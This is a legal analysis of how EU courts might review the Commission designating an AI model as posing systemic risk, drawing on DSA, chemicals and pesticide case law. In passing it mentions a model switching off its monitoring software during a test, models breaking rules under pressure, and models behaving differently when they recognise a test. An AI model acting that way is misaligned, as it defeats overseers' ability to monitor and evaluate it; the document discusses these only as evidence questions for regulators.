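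Amazon had itself reported more than 45 million monthly users (Pingen, 2025, in *GC*), so it challenged the threshold rule, Article 33(1) of the DSA, as unlawful (Global Freedom of Expression, 2026). The General Court dismissed the action, accepting that the legislature could treat marketplaces of that size as a source of systemic risk. A provider that challenged the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations as arbitrary would probably fail too. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but so is a marketplace's number of users, and the AI Act at least lets the provider rebut the presumption.

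Technius, which operates the adult streaming site Stripchat, came closest to arguing about actual risk. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation that supported the Commission in the case, quotes the company's claim that Stripchat "does not pose the systemic risks" the DSA addresses. Technius also argued that new user data showed the Commission should never have designated the site. By then the Commission had revoked the designation, Brandstätter (2025) reports in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*. Baldari (2026) reports in *Il Tribunale UE conferma* that the General Court upheld the original decision.

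Technius could not overturn its designation with the new data or the claim that Stripchat was harmless. A platform's status under the DSA depends on its user numbers, so a platform cannot avoid designation by showing that it poses little risk. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider can rebut the presumption based on training compute by showing that its model poses little risk.

In both the Technius and Marketplace cases, the court ruled even though the designation was no longer in force. Repeal ends a designation's effects only from then on, while annulment also removes its past effects. This matters for AI providers because a model may well be obsolete before the court rules on its case.

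### Could an evaluation method have the wrong legal form?

Very large platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel case brought by Meta concerned the fees for 2023. The fees depended partly on user numbers, which the Commission estimated using a common method it had devised. It set out this method in the individual decisions that told each company what to pay.

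The General Court annulled both companies' fee decisions in September 2025. The judges held that the method was an essential part of the fee calculation, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act instead of in individual decisions. They did not reject the method as inaccurate. They kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

An evaluation method could fail for the same reason if the Commission used it as a general rule without adopting it in a delegated act on benchmarks. For example, if the AI Office decided that any model scoring above 60 percent on its own hacking benchmark presents systemic risk, and the Commission applied that threshold to one provider after another, a provider could argue that the Commission had legislated without following the required procedure.

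The argument would be weaker if the Commission chose a test for a single model and weighed the result alongside the other criteria in Annex XIII, which already mentions benchmarks and evaluations. The Zalando ruling supports this view. A week before it annulled the fees, the General Court upheld Zalando's designation even though the Commission had made it without first adopting a delegated act on counting users.

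If the Commission uses different tests for different models, providers may complain of unequal treatment, but a uniform test with a fixed pass mark looks more like a rule that needs a delegated act. The Commission could avoid both problems by first adopting the uniform test in a delegated act, but that would take months, and the test might be out of date by then.

If the court annulled a designation because the Commission had used the wrong legal form, the provider might not be free of it immediately. As in the fee cases, the court could keep the designation in force while the Commission corrected the error.

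### Requests to suspend a designation

ByteDance and Amazon asked the courts to suspend their obligations until judgment, but both ultimately failed. ByteDance argued that complying with the DMA could reveal strategic information about how TikTok profiles its users. The President of the General Court rejected the request in February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown a real risk of serious and irreparable harm.

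In September 2023, the President of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site, which Amazon said would expose confidential information, but refused to suspend its duty to offer customers recommendations that do not rely on profiling. In March 2024, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension. The Vice-President accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious harm without the suspension, but gave more weight to the public interest in the DSA, because a suspension might have delayed the DSA's aims for years.

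An AI provider would have to overcome the same public interest argument, and evidence that its model was dangerous would strengthen that argument. Most of its duties would also require it to give information to the AI Office in confidence, which does less obvious damage than publishing it. The provider might have a better chance of delaying its appearance on the public list of models with systemic risk, since a later judgment cannot fully repair a reputation, but Amazon's experience suggests that this would also be difficult.

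A provider could more realistically aim for a faster judgment. ByteDance obtained an expedited procedure and received its ruling eight months after it sued, whereas Meta waited more than two and a half years. But ByteDance had to withdraw some of its arguments to make the case short enough. A provider that wanted to contest the design, results and interpretation of several model evaluations would find it much harder to shorten its case.

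### How far the comparison holds

In the rebuttal cases, the company had to prove that it was an exception, whereas the Commission has to prove its case when it designates a model under Article 52(4) of the AI Act. A provider might dispute the prompts and tools the testers used, the number of attempts they allowed, and whether a laboratory result indicates any danger in practice. The platform rulings offer little guidance on such disputes, because ByteDance and Amazon did not contest their basic figures and Zalando disputed whom to count.

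The DMA has a closer equivalent, in which the Commission designates a company below the thresholds after examining qualitative factors such as network effects and the difficulty of switching to a rival. PPC Land reports that in the Opera case the General Court distinguished sharply between this route and designation under the thresholds. A company that meets the thresholds bears the burden of rebuttal, and a market investigation should take about five months. The qualitative route has its own criteria and a 12-month period. None of the rulings in the table concerns a qualitative designation. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into cloud services run by Amazon and Microsoft that do not meet the thresholds. AI providers would learn more from a court ruling on a qualitative designation than from another dispute about user numbers.

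Some of the courts' reasoning should still apply to contested tests. In the Opera case, the General Court held that the Commission cannot rely only on what a company submits. It must consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably obtain, though it need not search for everything connected with the case. The Commission had sent questionnaires to competitors and business users and had checked its browser usage data against other sources, and the court considered that sufficient. For an AI model, the equivalent might be asking outside evaluators for their results and checking whether a second test supports the same conclusion.

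The ByteDance and Meta rulings also show the value of having more than one piece of evidence. An error leads to annulment only if it could have changed the outcome. A flaw in the Commission's only test would probably lead to annulment, but if the Commission relied on three independent tests and one were flawed, the designation might survive on the other two.

If an AI service has enough users, the Commission can avoid these difficulties by using the DSA. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). It could do so based on user numbers, without proving anything about the underlying model's capabilities. This option is not available for a dangerous model that few people use.

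## How closely do the courts examine the science behind a decision?

The EU courts look closely for gaps and faulty reasoning in the science behind a decision, but they leave the scientific answer to the authority. The Commission wins most of these cases, but it has lost some over a single fact that its experts had but did not address.

The best examples come from chemicals law. The Commission uses laboratory tests to classify substances as dangerous, and manufacturers go to court to dispute how the tests worked or what the results mean. An AI provider challenging a designation based on alignment evidence would make the same kind of argument.

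### What the judges check

The basic rule comes from *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), a dispute over customs duty on an electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich had imported from Japan. Scientific instruments were exempt from duty if no manufacturer in the European Community made an equivalent. The Commission refused the exemption because it believed that a European company did. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs discretion over technical questions like this one, but held that this discretion makes procedural guarantees even more important. The Commission must fulfil its duty of care, let the person concerned comment, and give adequate reasons.

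The reasoning is practical, since judges are badly placed to decide whether two microscopes are equivalent but can check whether anyone with suitable knowledge compared them and whether the university had a chance to explain what it needed. The Court of Justice found that the Commission had breached all three duties and declared its decision invalid.

The fullest list of what judges check comes from a merger case. Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, a leading maker of plastic-bottle machines. The Commission banned the merger in October 2001 because, according to Agence Europe, it thought Tetra Laval would use its power over carton customers to steer those switching to plastic towards Sidel's machines. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) annulled the ban for manifest errors of assessment. The Commission appealed, arguing that the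 judges should have deferred more to its findings.

In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. It held that the Commission's discretion over economic matters does not stop judges from reviewing how it interprets economic data. They must check:

- that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent;
- that it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation;
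- that it can support the conclusions the Commission draws from it.

The courts now apply the same checks to scientific evidence. Suppose the Commission relies on a test in which a model broke into 14 of 20 simulated company networks. To check accuracy and reliability, the judges might compare the reported score with the logs and ask whether a second run gave a similar result. To check completeness, they might ask whether the Commission considered that nobody was defending the simulated networks. Even if the test passed both checks, they could ask whether it supports the conclusion that the model matches the most advanced ones, since showing this would require results for those models too.

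The Court of Justice added that this review matters even more when a decision depends on a prediction. The Commission's case against Tetra Laval was a forecast of how the company would behave after the merger, and the chain of cause and effect was hard to make out. A designation based on alignment evidence would also depend on a forecast, because the Commission would have to predict harm on the EU market from a model's behaviour in a test.

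To prove a manifest error, a company must still produce enough evidence to make the authority's assessment implausible, which is hard if competent scientists disagree on the point. It usually has a better chance if it can show that the authority never examined a fact that could have changed the result.

Quack, Ehlermann and colleagues, in *Antitrust and Competition Law Update*, concluded from the Tetra Laval ruling that the lower court's judgment on how the Commission uses evidence in merger cases would in practice be final. The Court of Justice can still intervene if the lower court exceeds the limits of judicial review, since those limits are a question of law. It did so in the titanium dioxide case.

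### The titanium dioxide case

The General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) concerned the classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, cosmetics, medicines and toys. In May 2016 the French food, environmental and occupational safety agency, ANSES, proposed classifying it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In September 2017 the Committee for Risk Assessment of the European Chemicals Agency agreed by consensus on a lower category, suspected carcinogen. The Commission followed the committee in a regulation published in February 2020, which covered powders in which at least 1 percent of the material consists of particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

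The committee relied above all on the Heinrich study, in which rats that inhaled titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. But DLA Piper's *EU court annuls regulation on titanium dioxide* reports that ANSES itself had considered the study unreliable because of the rat population used and because the researchers tested only one dose, which was excessive.

The dose mattered because lungs can clear only a limited amount of dust. Cells called macrophages swallow inhaled particles and help to clear them. If there is too much dust, the cells cannot keep up, and the resulting inflammation can lead to tumours. Many other fine dusts may have the same effect, so tumours in badly overloaded lungs are weak evidence about titanium dioxide in particular. The committee therefore had to decide whether the overload in the Heinrich study was low enough for the results to count.

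The committee calculated the overload using the Morrow calculation, which depends on how much space the dust takes up in the lungs. It worked out that volume by dividing the dust's mass by the density of single particles of titanium dioxide, roughly 4 grams per cubic centimetre. At that density, 4 milligrams of dust fill 1 cubic millimetre. But the tiny particles in the study tend to clump together, leaving gaps between them. If the clumps were only half as dense as the particles, the same 4 milligrams would fill 2 cubic millimetres, and the calculated overload would double. The committee may therefore have underestimated the overload and placed too much trust in the study.

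Manufacturers and users of titanium dioxide sued, and the General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the judges found that single particles are always denser than the clumps. The committee had not accounted for the clumping, so its finding of an acceptable overload was implausible. The Commission made the same manifest error by following the committee.

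The General Court's second reason was that the hazard did not meet the legal test. EU law allows the Commission to classify a substance as carcinogenic only if it has the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. The committee itself had described the hazard as "non-intrinsic in a classical sense", because it arose only when particles of a certain size overloaded the lungs.

### Why the higher court disagreed but upheld the result

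France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to set aside the ruling and send the case back. Fieldfisher's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025) quotes her view that "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists". She argued that the General Court had acknowledged that the committee knew about clumping and had considered its effect on density. In her view, the judges simply disagreed with the committee's choice of the standard value, which was the committee's decision to make.

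Ćapeta conceded that the committee had not clearly explained its choice, but she thought this did not prove that it had ignored a relevant fact. On her approach, a court could still annul a classification if the option the Commission chose was "scientifically impossible". Fieldfisher, which advises companies on regulation, objects that this test is almost impossible to meet and would leave judicial review largely ineffective.

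The Court of Justice took a middle position in its judgment of 1 August 2025 (C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P). It agreed with Ćapeta that the General Court had overstepped its role. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) explains that choosing an appropriate density required a scientific assessment that was not for the judges to make. But the Court upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the Heinrich study.

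Ćapeta and the Court of Justice disagreed about what an authority has to show. Ćapeta thought it was enough that the committee knew about the clumping, but the court required evidence that the committee had taken it into account when choosing the density. In the passages that Fieldfisher quotes, the court held that the committee's opinion "contained nothing which would have enabled the General Court to conclude" that it had done so. Scientific uncertainty about the clumps did not excuse the committee from dealing with them.

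A better explanation might therefore have saved the classification. If the committee had written that it knew the particles clumped, had considered lower densities, and had kept the standard value because the clumps break up in the lungs, companies disputing that explanation would have had to show that it was implausible. The judges could not have rejected it just because they preferred another density.

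Altius' *Titanium dioxide* (2025), another law firm's analysis, says judges may find an error in a technical assessment but may not supply the right answer. It calls this distinction subtle, because finding an error often means engaging with the same considerations that determine the correct result. The criticism is fair. The Court of Justice could fault the committee for ignoring clumping only because it accepted that clumping mattered, which is itself a scientific judgment. That judgment was easy, since clumps plainly take up more room than the same mass of solid particles. A court would find it much harder to judge whether a disputed factor mattered, and would probably defer more to the authority.

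France and the Commission also argued that the Heinrich study was not decisive, because the committee had weighed all the evidence together. Ćapeta agreed, and thought that calling one study decisive conflicted with weighing the evidence as a whole. The Court of Justice saw no conflict, since an authority that considers all the evidence may still give some of it more weight. It found from the wording of the committee's opinion that the Morrow calculation had been decisive in the committee's acceptance of the study, and it treated the other evidence as supporting material.

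The Court of Justice did not decide what "intrinsic property" means, because the flaw in the study was enough to annul the classification. Ćapeta had favoured a broad meaning that included dangers from a substance's form or use. A similar dispute could arise if a model showed a dangerous capability only when testers gave it special tools, and the provider argued that the danger came from the tools. The provider's argument would be weaker than the manufacturers', because Annex XIII of the AI Act mentions a model's access to tools.

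### Coal tar pitch and the limits of an official method

The Commission had lost in a similar way over coal tar pitch, the residue from distilling coal tar. In 2013 it classified pitch as highly toxic to aquatic life, using a method in EU chemicals law that adds up the toxicity of a mixture's components. Sixteen components of pitch counted as toxic, and together they made up 9.2 percent of it.

The Commission's calculation assumed that all sixteen could dissolve in water. But the background document to the chemicals agency's opinion gave the maximum solubility of pitch as 0.0014 percent, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Bilbaina de Alquitranes and Others* (2017). The Commission had in effect assumed a solubility more than 6,500 times the maximum in its own file. Fieldfisher's *EU court partially annuls classification of coal tar pitch* reports that the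 Commission could not give a convincing answer when the General Court asked where it had taken the low solubility into account. The General Court annulled the classification in 2015.

On appeal, the Commission argued that it had followed the legal method exactly, that the method did not mention the solubility of the whole mixture, and that it had no discretion once the total passed the legal threshold. Denmark and Germany agreed that the rules did not require the Commission to consider solubility. The producers replied that an authority will reach absurd results if it may not look at facts that contradict its assumptions. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in 2017, holding that the Commission's duty to act diligently required it to consider relevant facts even if the method did not list them.

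This ruling limits how much an official AI benchmark could protect the Commission. Suppose the Commission adopted a hacking benchmark in a delegated act, and a model scored above the pass mark because solutions to half the tasks had appeared in its training data. The Commission could not ignore this just because the act did not mention training data. It would have to correct the score or explain why the result still showed a high level of skill.

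In both chemicals cases, the fact that led to the classification's annulment was already in the authority's documents. The Commission likewise knew about Meta's new listing limits when it designated Marketplace. A provider would therefore search the Commission's file for warnings it had received and not answered, and would likely start with an outside evaluator's own list of a test's limitations.

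### Does this kind of review favour industry?

Legal scholars have counted 102 rulings between 2010 and 2020 in which the EU courts decided whether a measure regulating risks was valid. Such measures cover products including chemicals, pesticides and medicines. In 89 of the cases, the applicants sought to annul implementing or delegated measures. Companies and other economic actors brought 68 of those, public interest litigants 14, and member states 7. Excluding the member states' cases and disputes over access to documents, companies brought 60 and public interest groups only 4.

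The applicants in those 64 cases alleged an error of assessment 33 times, more often than any other ground, and invoked the precautionary principle 5 times. The authorities won most of the cases, so close review has not made it easy for companies to overturn EU decisions.

The scholars who counted the cases nevertheless think that the system favours industry. Companies supply much of the scientific information on which regulators rely, and they are usually the only ones who can challenge the regulators' decisions in court. A campaign group that took part in a public consultation generally cannot sue if the authority ignored its comments. When judges check whether an authority considered all the relevant evidence, they tend to check only the evidence that the company accuses it of ignoring. An authority therefore risks a lawsuit for overlooking evidence that a product is safe, but hardly ever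 for overlooking evidence that it is dangerous. The scholars want the courts to let more people sue and to read the procedural duties as protecting the public too. Failing that, the scholars would prefer less intrusive review.

*EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, by the campaign group foodwatch, makes the more specific complaint that the industry refused to give the authorities adequate information about the nano-sized forms of titanium dioxide. If so, the companies won because the committee had not properly analysed a feature of the particles that the companies had disclosed too little about. An AI provider could similarly withhold its own test results and then accuse the Commission of overlooking them. The Commission could guard against this by formally requesting the results before it decides and recording any refusal.

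Other scholars welcome close review because it pushes authorities to gather better evidence and explain how they used it. They argue that an authority has good reason to deal with awkward facts before it decides if it knows judges will read its reasoning. Fieldfisher defends the titanium dioxide ruling on similar grounds, though the firm is hardly neutral, since two of its lawyers represented the coal tar producers. The General Court took the same approach in *Pfizer* (2002), where it required scientific advice to be excellent, transparent and independent.

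A case about the solvent 1-bromopropane, which the Commission had made subject to authorisation, gives some support for this. ICL-IP complained that the Commission had relied on figures in the registration file and ignored newer ones. Some of the newer information contradicted what the company had originally registered. The General Court examined the complaint at length and rejected it. The chemicals agency had answered the company's comments and explained why they did not change its conclusions, and the Commission was entitled to rely mainly on the registration data. An AI provider might have the same difficulty if it described its model as one of the best in its technical documentation and then told the court that the model was mediocre.

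The two views are compatible. Close review can make authorities explain their decisions better without letting anyone challenge a decision as too lenient. The AI Act will probably have the same imbalance. Hardly anyone could challenge a refusal to designate a model, so the Commission would have more reason to fear losing a case over a weak designation than being sued for not making one.

### One missing factor in the main test

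The chemicals rulings concerned regulations that applied to everyone who sold the substances, and the courts accept less detailed reasons for general rules than for individual decisions. A designation would be an individual decision against one provider, so the General Court would probably expect at least as much explanation from the Commission as it did for titanium dioxide.

The provider would also benefit sooner from a win than a challenger to a regulation would, because the annulment of an individual decision normally takes effect at once, even if the Commission appeals. When the General Court annuls a regulation, the annulment takes effect only once the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed. The titanium dioxide classification stayed in force for more than two and a half years after the Commission first lost. The coal tar producers asked the Court of Justice to suspend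 their classification during the appeal, but its Vice-President refused.

If the Commission relied on one main test, a single important omission could be enough for the court to annul the designation. Adding weaker evidence would not necessarily help. In the titanium dioxide case, the committee had other studies too, but the judges still treated the Heinrich study as decisive.

The direction of the error also matters. Ignoring the clumping made the evidence against titanium dioxide look more reliable than it may have been. In an AI test, leaked answers or hints from the testers could make a model look more capable than it is, so a provider could complain if the Commission ignored them. Poor elicitation, where testers do not push a model hard enough, usually makes it look less capable than it is. A provider would gain little by arguing that better testing would have made its model look more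 dangerous.

Propensity tests raise a problem more like lung overload. Testers sometimes put a model under extreme pressure, for example by giving it a goal it can reach only by breaking a rule. If the model breaks the rule, the provider can argue that the artificial situation caused the result and that most models would do the same. The Commission would need to compare the model with others under the same pressure, or show that it also misbehaves in more ordinary conditions. Evaluation awareness could distort the results in either direction, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or behave worse because it treats the scenario as a game.

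If the Commission adopted the conclusions of the scientific panel or an outside evaluator, any manifest error in their work would become an error in its own decision, as happened with titanium dioxide. Before designating a model, it should compare the experts' report with the provider's comments and with any warnings in its own file. For each serious objection to the main test, it should explain in the decision what it checked and why the result still holds, or why it gave the test less weight.

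## How much scientific uncertainty will the courts accept?

The EU courts accept a good deal of uncertainty about whether a harm will happen, as long as the risk is supported by scientific data rather than speculation. This follows from the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a risk before science has fully established it. The EU institutions have used the principle to win cases in which their own scientific advisers thought the evidence was incomplete. It is less clear that the Commission could rely on the principle for a designation, because the AI Act does not mention it.

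### Antibiotics in animal feed

For many years farmers added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster on less food. From the 1970s, scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance to humans, leaving doctors without drugs they needed for dangerous infections. Nobody had proved this link when the Council of member states banned four of the antibiotics in December 1998, according to the court press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

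Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the evidence the Council had. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin in feed, relying mainly on a report from its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory warned that bacteria could become resistant to virginiamycin and to related drugs called streptogramins, and that the resistance could reach humans. But Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, so the laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat.

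The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded in July 1998 that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It thought a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats as evidence that resistance could pass from animals to humans. The committee replied that the study added nothing new, but the Council went ahead with the ban. Pfizer accused the Council of pursuing an unrealistic "zero risk" policy for political reasons.

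The court dismissed Pfizer's case (T-13/99) in September 2002. On the same day, with much the same reasoning, it dismissed *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a parallel case about another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc. It held in *Alpharma* that the institutions do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious it would be. However, the data available at the time must adequately support the risk, and the institutions cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The court also agreed with the companies that zero risk is not a proper standard, because nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm.

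When the evidence is more than conjecture but less than proof, the authority has a political choice to make. Scientists estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, and the authority decides how much risk society should accept. It can consider how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be. The court therefore lets an authority act on a fairly low probability if the possible harm is serious enough.

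Pfizer lost because the Council had three scientific studies that supported a link between virginiamycin in animal feed and antibiotic resistance in humans. Pfizer argued that the studies did not settle the question. The court answered that the Council did not have to wait for more research, because precaution is meant to prevent harm before it appears.

Pfizer also argued that resistance would do little harm, since Danish hospitals had treated the relevant infections successfully, new antibiotics were available, and the resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems. The court rejected this argument because scientists had observed resistance worldwide and it was virtually irreversible, doctors needed a choice of antibiotics, and protecting vulnerable patients was a legitimate aim. The court also allowed the Council to depart from its committee's advice, subject to strict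 conditions about expert evidence.

There was less evidence about bacitracin zinc, because nobody had asked the committee for an opinion on it. The court still accepted the ban because the Council had research on related antibiotics and reports from international and national bodies. The Commission might similarly use tests of one AI model as evidence about a closely related one, such as a later version built on the same base model. Unlike an antibiotic's chemistry, a model's behaviour can change considerably with a little further training, so the Commission would need a reason to believe that the results carried over.

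### Pesticides and bees

In May 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found high acute risks to honeybees from dust that drifts during sowing, from nectar and pollen, and from droplets that treated maize plants exude. EFSA also reported many gaps in the data, including on the long-term survival of colonies.

Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions. The General Court dismissed their actions in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), and the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal (C-499/18 P) in May 2021. The appeal judgment shows how the courts apply the precautionary principle to incomplete evidence.

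The Commission had to provide "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the conditions for approval, but it did not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. Bayer then had to prove that its products met the conditions. This shift in the burden of proof greatly helped the Commission, but it depended on EU pesticides law, which makes producers prove that their substances qualify for approval. The AI Act has no such rule for designations under Article 52(4), so reasonable doubt about a model's safety would probably not be enough to justify one.

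One of Bayer's objections was that the Commission had relied on EFSA's calculations of the risk to individual bees, whereas the legal test concerned the survival of colonies. All sides accepted that the two were correlated, but nobody knew how many bees a colony could lose before it was in danger. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could act without knowing that number.

There is a similar gap between a model that misbehaves in a laboratory and large-scale harm in the EU. But researchers disagree about how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in normal use, so this link, unlike the one in the bee case, is not agreed. The Commission would have to show that the link exists before it could reasonably leave the size of the effect uncertain.

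The restrictions also covered spraying the leaves of many crops, which EFSA had not assessed. The General Court allowed this only if the Commission could reasonably assume that spraying posed risks similar to those of the uses EFSA had assessed. The court found that studies of the chemicals moving down from the leaves were too weak to support this assumption. But it accepted that the chemicals could spread through the plant another way, because some of the spray lands on the soil, where roots can absorb it and carry it upward.

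The Commission won on this point because it had a plausible mechanism. If testers saw a model switch off its monitoring software during a programming task, the Commission could perhaps extend the finding to other work in which the model has similar tools and permissions. It would need another explanation before assuming the model was dangerous when answering medical questions.

The Commission had also banned amateur gardeners from using the insecticides because it considered them less likely than professionals to follow the instructions. Nobody had established how often misuse happened, but a survey that Bayer itself submitted showed that 34 percent of people read the instructions on such products only sometimes or never. The courts accepted this as enough for such toxic substances. This would help the Commission argue that some users will remove a model's safeguards. It would need some evidence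 that people do this, but not an exact rate.

Bayer complained that EFSA had worked too fast. The General Court thought more time would probably have allowed a more complete assessment, but accepted a period of about eight months. The Court of Justice added that the Commission did not have to wait for studies already under way or give Bayer time to fill the gaps with new ones. An AI provider therefore could not count on delaying a designation by promising a better evaluation later.

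The Commission must still take proper account of the facts it has, which it failed to do with titanium dioxide. In Alpharma, the court held that the duty of care matters even more when an authority acts on incomplete knowledge.

A Bayer spokesperson exaggerated in complaining after the appeal that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, a remark reported in Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021). The General Court has annulled precautionary restrictions, including some on another insecticide on the same day it ruled against Bayer. In November 2024 it annulled the main provisions of a Commission regulation on plant extracts in food, although Brick Court Chambers' *EU General Court annuls operative provisions of Commission Regulation* (2024) describes this as a rare step.

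### Why the Commission lost on fipronil

The Commission restricted the other insecticide, BASF's fipronil, in August 2013, also to protect bees. BASF challenged the restrictions (T-584/13), and the General Court annulled most of them. Its press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), explains that the Commission had not assessed how the consequences of acting compared with those of doing nothing. The court held that this omission breached the precautionary principle itself. BASF lost only on the ban on treated seeds, which it could not challenge because it did not sell such seeds.

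The Commission had done little more for the neonicotinoids. In January 2013 its staff sent the responsible commissioner a note with an annex that mentioned the main results of a study, supplied by the companies, on how a ban would affect the economy, jobs and the environment. Bayer dismissed this summary as four bullet points. The staff also acknowledged in the note that the Commission did not have a full overview of alternative products. The General Court was satisfied because the Commission had informed itself of the likely effects and taken them into account. The court did not require a formal report or precise cost estimates.

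Both cases involve proportionality, a general principle of EU law. A measure must be suitable for its aim, and if several suitable measures are available, the authority must choose the least burdensome. The measure's disadvantages must also not be disproportionate to the aim. In fields where an authority has wide discretion, the courts annul a measure on this ground only if it is manifestly inappropriate. But an authority that never considered the disadvantages of its measure cannot show that it weighed them against the benefits, and the Commission had not considered them in the fipronil case.

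The reach of the fipronil ruling is uncertain. In Bayer's appeal, the Court of Justice noted that the pesticides law prescribes no specific way to check proportionality. The Court did not decide whether the law separately requires the Commission to compare the effects of acting and not acting, because the Commission had already done so.

Proportionality should be a fairly weak argument against a designation. Once the Commission designates a model, all the duties in Article 55 apply, so the Commission cannot choose a milder set. A provider could argue that an information request or a voluntary commitment would have been enough. The Commission could reply that the duties leave the provider free to keep selling the model, whereas the measures against Pfizer and Bayer prohibited sales or uses of their products.

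A small company that publishes its model's weights would have a better argument, because it would lose its exemptions and might struggle to pay for the required testing. The Commission should at least write a short note on what the designation would cost the provider and what might happen without it. The Commission would need a much fuller analysis to restrict or recall the model later.

### Does the precautionary principle apply to the AI Act?

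The Treaty mentions the precautionary principle only in connection with environmental policy, but the courts have never confined it to that field. In Alpharma, the court applied it to an agricultural policy measure because the Treaty requires the EU to protect human health in all its policies. In the 2018 insecticide cases, the General Court described the principle as giving public health, safety and the environment priority over economic interests.

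The AI Act shares some of these aims. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that Article 1(1) aims for a high level of protection for health, safety, fundamental rights and the environment. The Act is partly an internal market law, and under Article 114 of the Treaty, the Commission must start from a high level of protection when it proposes such laws on health and safety. A model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens public health at least as directly as an antibiotic in pig feed does.

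The Act's definition of risk, which combines probability and severity, also supports this view, because the court in Alpharma described the purpose of a risk assessment in almost the same terms. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach to measuring risk. If they are right, a low probability of catastrophe could count for more than a high probability of minor harm. However, they are writing about the classification of AI systems, and the rules for general-purpose models are different.

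The main argument against applying the precautionary principle is that legislators expressly based EU pesticides law on it but did not do the same in the AI Act. The Act instead sets its own conditions, and Article 51(1)(b) requires that a model *has* equivalent capabilities or impact, not that it might have them.

A provider could add that the legislators already addressed uncertainty through the compute presumption, and that the threshold would serve little purpose if the Commission could designate any smaller model on the basis of reasonable doubt. The precautionary principle also fits some of the Act's concerns badly, because the courts developed it for physical dangers such as disease and pollution and have had little reason to apply it to the manipulation of voters.

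A court would most likely apply the precautionary principle to part of the decision. The Commission has to establish what the model can do and then predict what harm might follow. The principle suits the prediction, particularly where lives are at stake. It is much less suited to deciding whether a model matches the most advanced ones, because that is a fact about existing models that testers can investigate. Even in the Bayer case, the Court of Justice required the Commission to satisfy the legal test about colonies.

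The Commission also could not rely on uncertainty caused by its own failure to investigate. In Afton Chemical (C-343/09), a 2010 ruling on a fuel additive, the Court of Justice required an authority first to identify the possible harm and then to assess it comprehensively with the most reliable data available. The precautionary principle justifies restrictions where it "proves to be impossible" to determine the risk with certainty, as quoted in a presentation published by EUFJE, an association of European environmental judges. The Commission would struggle to meet that condition if the AI Office could have settled the question with a week of testing.

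Invoking the precautionary principle would give a provider another argument against the designation. The Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution calls for it to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and the courts check whether an institution has followed such guidance. A designation that relied on precaution without this analysis could fail for the same reason as the fipronil restrictions. The Commission would be safer trying to satisfy the Act's conditions with ordinary evidence and using precaution only as a supporting argument.

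### The standard for predictions in merger cases

If the precautionary principle does not apply, a court might borrow the standard of proof for predictions in merger cases. The leading ruling is CK Telecoms (C-376/20 P, 2023). In 2016 the Commission blocked the mobile operator Three from buying its rival O2 in the United Kingdom, predicting higher prices and weaker competition. The General Court annulled the decision in 2020, partly because it thought the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside and held that the Commission only has to show that such harm is more likely than not.

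This standard looks far more demanding than the precautionary principle. If good evidence suggested a 10 percent chance that a model would help cause a major cyberattack within two years, the Commission could not say that the attack was more likely than not. But under the approach in Pfizer, it could act if it considered that risk unacceptable.

But the two standards may lead to similar results under the AI Act, because merger law and the Act require proof of different things. In a merger case, the Commission must show that the merger would significantly impede competition. To designate a model, it must show that the model presents a systemic risk, which can exist even if the harm is unlikely. The Commission could therefore meet the merger standard by showing that the 10 percent risk more likely than not exists. The definition of systemic risk supports this reading, since it covers "reasonably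 foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones.

The courts also have a reason not to apply the merger standard wholesale. EU merger law has no presumption in favour of approval or prohibition, so it makes sense to ask which outcome is more likely. The AI Act, by contrast, does not require the Commission to certify that undesignated models are safe. But a designation, like a merger prohibition, is an individual decision that imposes costs on one company, and judges may be reluctant to allow one on mere doubt.

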